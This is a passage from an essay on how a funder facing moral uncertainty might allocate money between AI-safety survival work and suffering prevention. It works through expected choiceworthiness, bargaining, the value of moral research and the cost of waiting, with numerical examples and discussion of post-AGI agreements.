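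The essay recommends dividing resources among several worldviews. A commenter replied that this follows only if one thinks AI safety work is slightly more likely to do good than harm. Someone who has no idea which is more likely has no more reason to support a cause than its opposite. The author agreed that the essay had moved between these two positions, and said the second would favor work with more immediate effects, such as caring for one's family or helping local animals. But the author admitted that this work also has unknown long-run effects, and that a child helped today might grow up to be a tyrant. The consequences of doing nothing are just as hard to predict.

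The commenter's distinction seems right, and it determines how serious the funder's problem is. If she can give a probability to each result, however rough, she can still use the procedures. The +10 for survival work could be the average of a 55% chance of 100 points of good and a 45% chance of 100 points of harm. On the same scale, the +4 for broadly accepted work would mean a 52% chance of good. If she had overestimated that chance by three percentage points, the project would be harmful in expectation on the upside-focused view and would no longer be broadly accepted.

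If she can't give probabilities at all, every procedure is affected, because each relies on the scores. Suppose she can say only that survival work is worth between −5 and 25 on the upside-focused view. Its expected choiceworthiness is then between −5 and 13, and MEC doesn't determine whether that is better than 3.6. My Favourite Theory has the same problem, since her favourite view no longer ranks the projects. Parliamentary delegates don't know how to vote, and bargaining representatives can't tell whether a deal would leave them better off. Separate budgets still determine how much money each view controls, but not how to spend it.

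Broad acceptance is the hardest standard to meet because it requires a positive score on every view. A project that looks acceptable may fail once the funder counts its indirect effects. Suppose the downside-focused score of 3 for broadly accepted work left out the possibility that reducing conflict also helps humanity spread through space. The score would fall to zero if this effect did 60% as much harm as survival work. Reducing conflict is still a reasonable candidate, but calling it broadly accepted is a prediction about its consequences. The funder should be less confident in that prediction than in the claim that people with different values dislike war.

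### What moral research is worth

If the funder can't find an option that suits every view, she might try to find out which view is correct. Plant describes the value of information as what a person would pay to get closer to the truth, and notes that information is valuable only if it improves a later decision. Under MEC, the funder can calculate this value for moral research in the same way as for a weather forecast. If she learned which view was correct, she would fund either survival work, for 10 points, or suffering prevention, for 5. Her expected payoff from choosing with that knowledge is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points, twice what she expects without it. She should therefore be willing to spend up to half her budget on finding out.

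She would learn much less from real moral research. The next table shows the value of a study that would leave her credence in the upside-focused view at one of two equally likely levels.

| Credence after the study | Best option at each level | Average score | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 40% | Survival work, or broadly accepted work | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 65% or 55% | Survival work, or broadly accepted work | 4.15 | 0.15 |
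| 62% or 58% | Survival work in both cases | 4 | 0 |

The last study is worthless because it would never change her decision. These figures also assume an exchange rate of one to one, so a funder who doubts that the two views have a common unit can't rely on them.

Plant prefers bargaining to MEC, but in a table comparing them he credits only MEC with accounting for the value of moral information and puts a question mark beside bargaining. He worries that representatives who expect to lose influence will oppose research. Whether they expect this depends on which forecasts they use. In the example of the study that would leave the upside-focused view with 80% or 40% credence, suppose the funder then divides her budget in proportion to her credences. By her own forecast, the view's share would still average 60%. A representative of that view who used her forecast would see no benefit in the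 study and would object to any cost.

But each representative is certain that its own view is correct, so it should expect good evidence to support that view. If the upside-focused view is correct, the study has a two-thirds chance of giving it an 80% share, and its average share is about 67%. If the downside-focused view is correct, its average share rises from 40% to 50%. Both representatives would therefore welcome the study. The upside-focused one would pay up to 10% of the budget for it, compared with about 23% under MEC.

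So bargaining can assign a value to moral research, provided the representatives trust the research to lead towards the truth. But that value reflects how much influence each representative expects to gain, not how much the research would improve the funder's decision. Both representatives might also welcome a study that could never change what she funds.

### Decisions that can't wait

If research takes time, the funder also has to consider what she loses by waiting. Suppose she had to hold her whole budget until the most informative study in the table was finished. Under MEC, waiting would be worthwhile if the chance of missing the opportunity to use the money was below about 23%, or about 8% a year for a three-year study. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years could easily think the risk is higher. Coefficient Giving cited the prospect of such AI arriving soon as one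 reason for expanding its AI grants so quickly in 2026.

Some opportunities also exist only while the outcome is unknown. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) challenges the common view that people should postpone lasting agreements until they know much more about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares these agreements to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes. Suppose two groups with different values each have a 50% chance of controlling all the resources after AGI, and the good each can do is proportional to the square root of the resources it controls. If they agree to share equally, each is sure of 71% of the most it could achieve, instead of an expected 50%. Once they know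 who has won, the winner has no reason to make the agreement.

The argument is convincing for deals like this one, but it doesn't show that people should settle moral questions early. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* also warns that early deals would let people commit to enormously important terms before they are wise enough, perhaps in a world where they could no longer recover their losses by working. It suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal, and limiting the share of future resources they can stake on it. With such a limit, they could secure part of the gain and still act on what they learned later about ethics.

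Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives another reason not to wait for moral agreement. It describes two ways humanity might deliberately reach a mostly great future. In one, most people come to accept the right moral view and act on it. In the other, only some do, and they reach that future by trading or compromising with everyone else. It presents the second as more likely. If so, work that makes it easier for people to trade and keep their agreements could be valuable even if moral philosophers never settle their disagreements.

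A funder with a new budget every year faces a less stark choice between acting and learning. She could spend 5% of this year's money on the most informative study and the rest on survival work. She would lose 0.2 points this year but could expect to gain 1.2 points next year if the results arrived in time. The study would be less useful if this year's grants helped to settle something permanent, such as which values the first superintelligent systems have, because she couldn't undo that if the results changed her mind.
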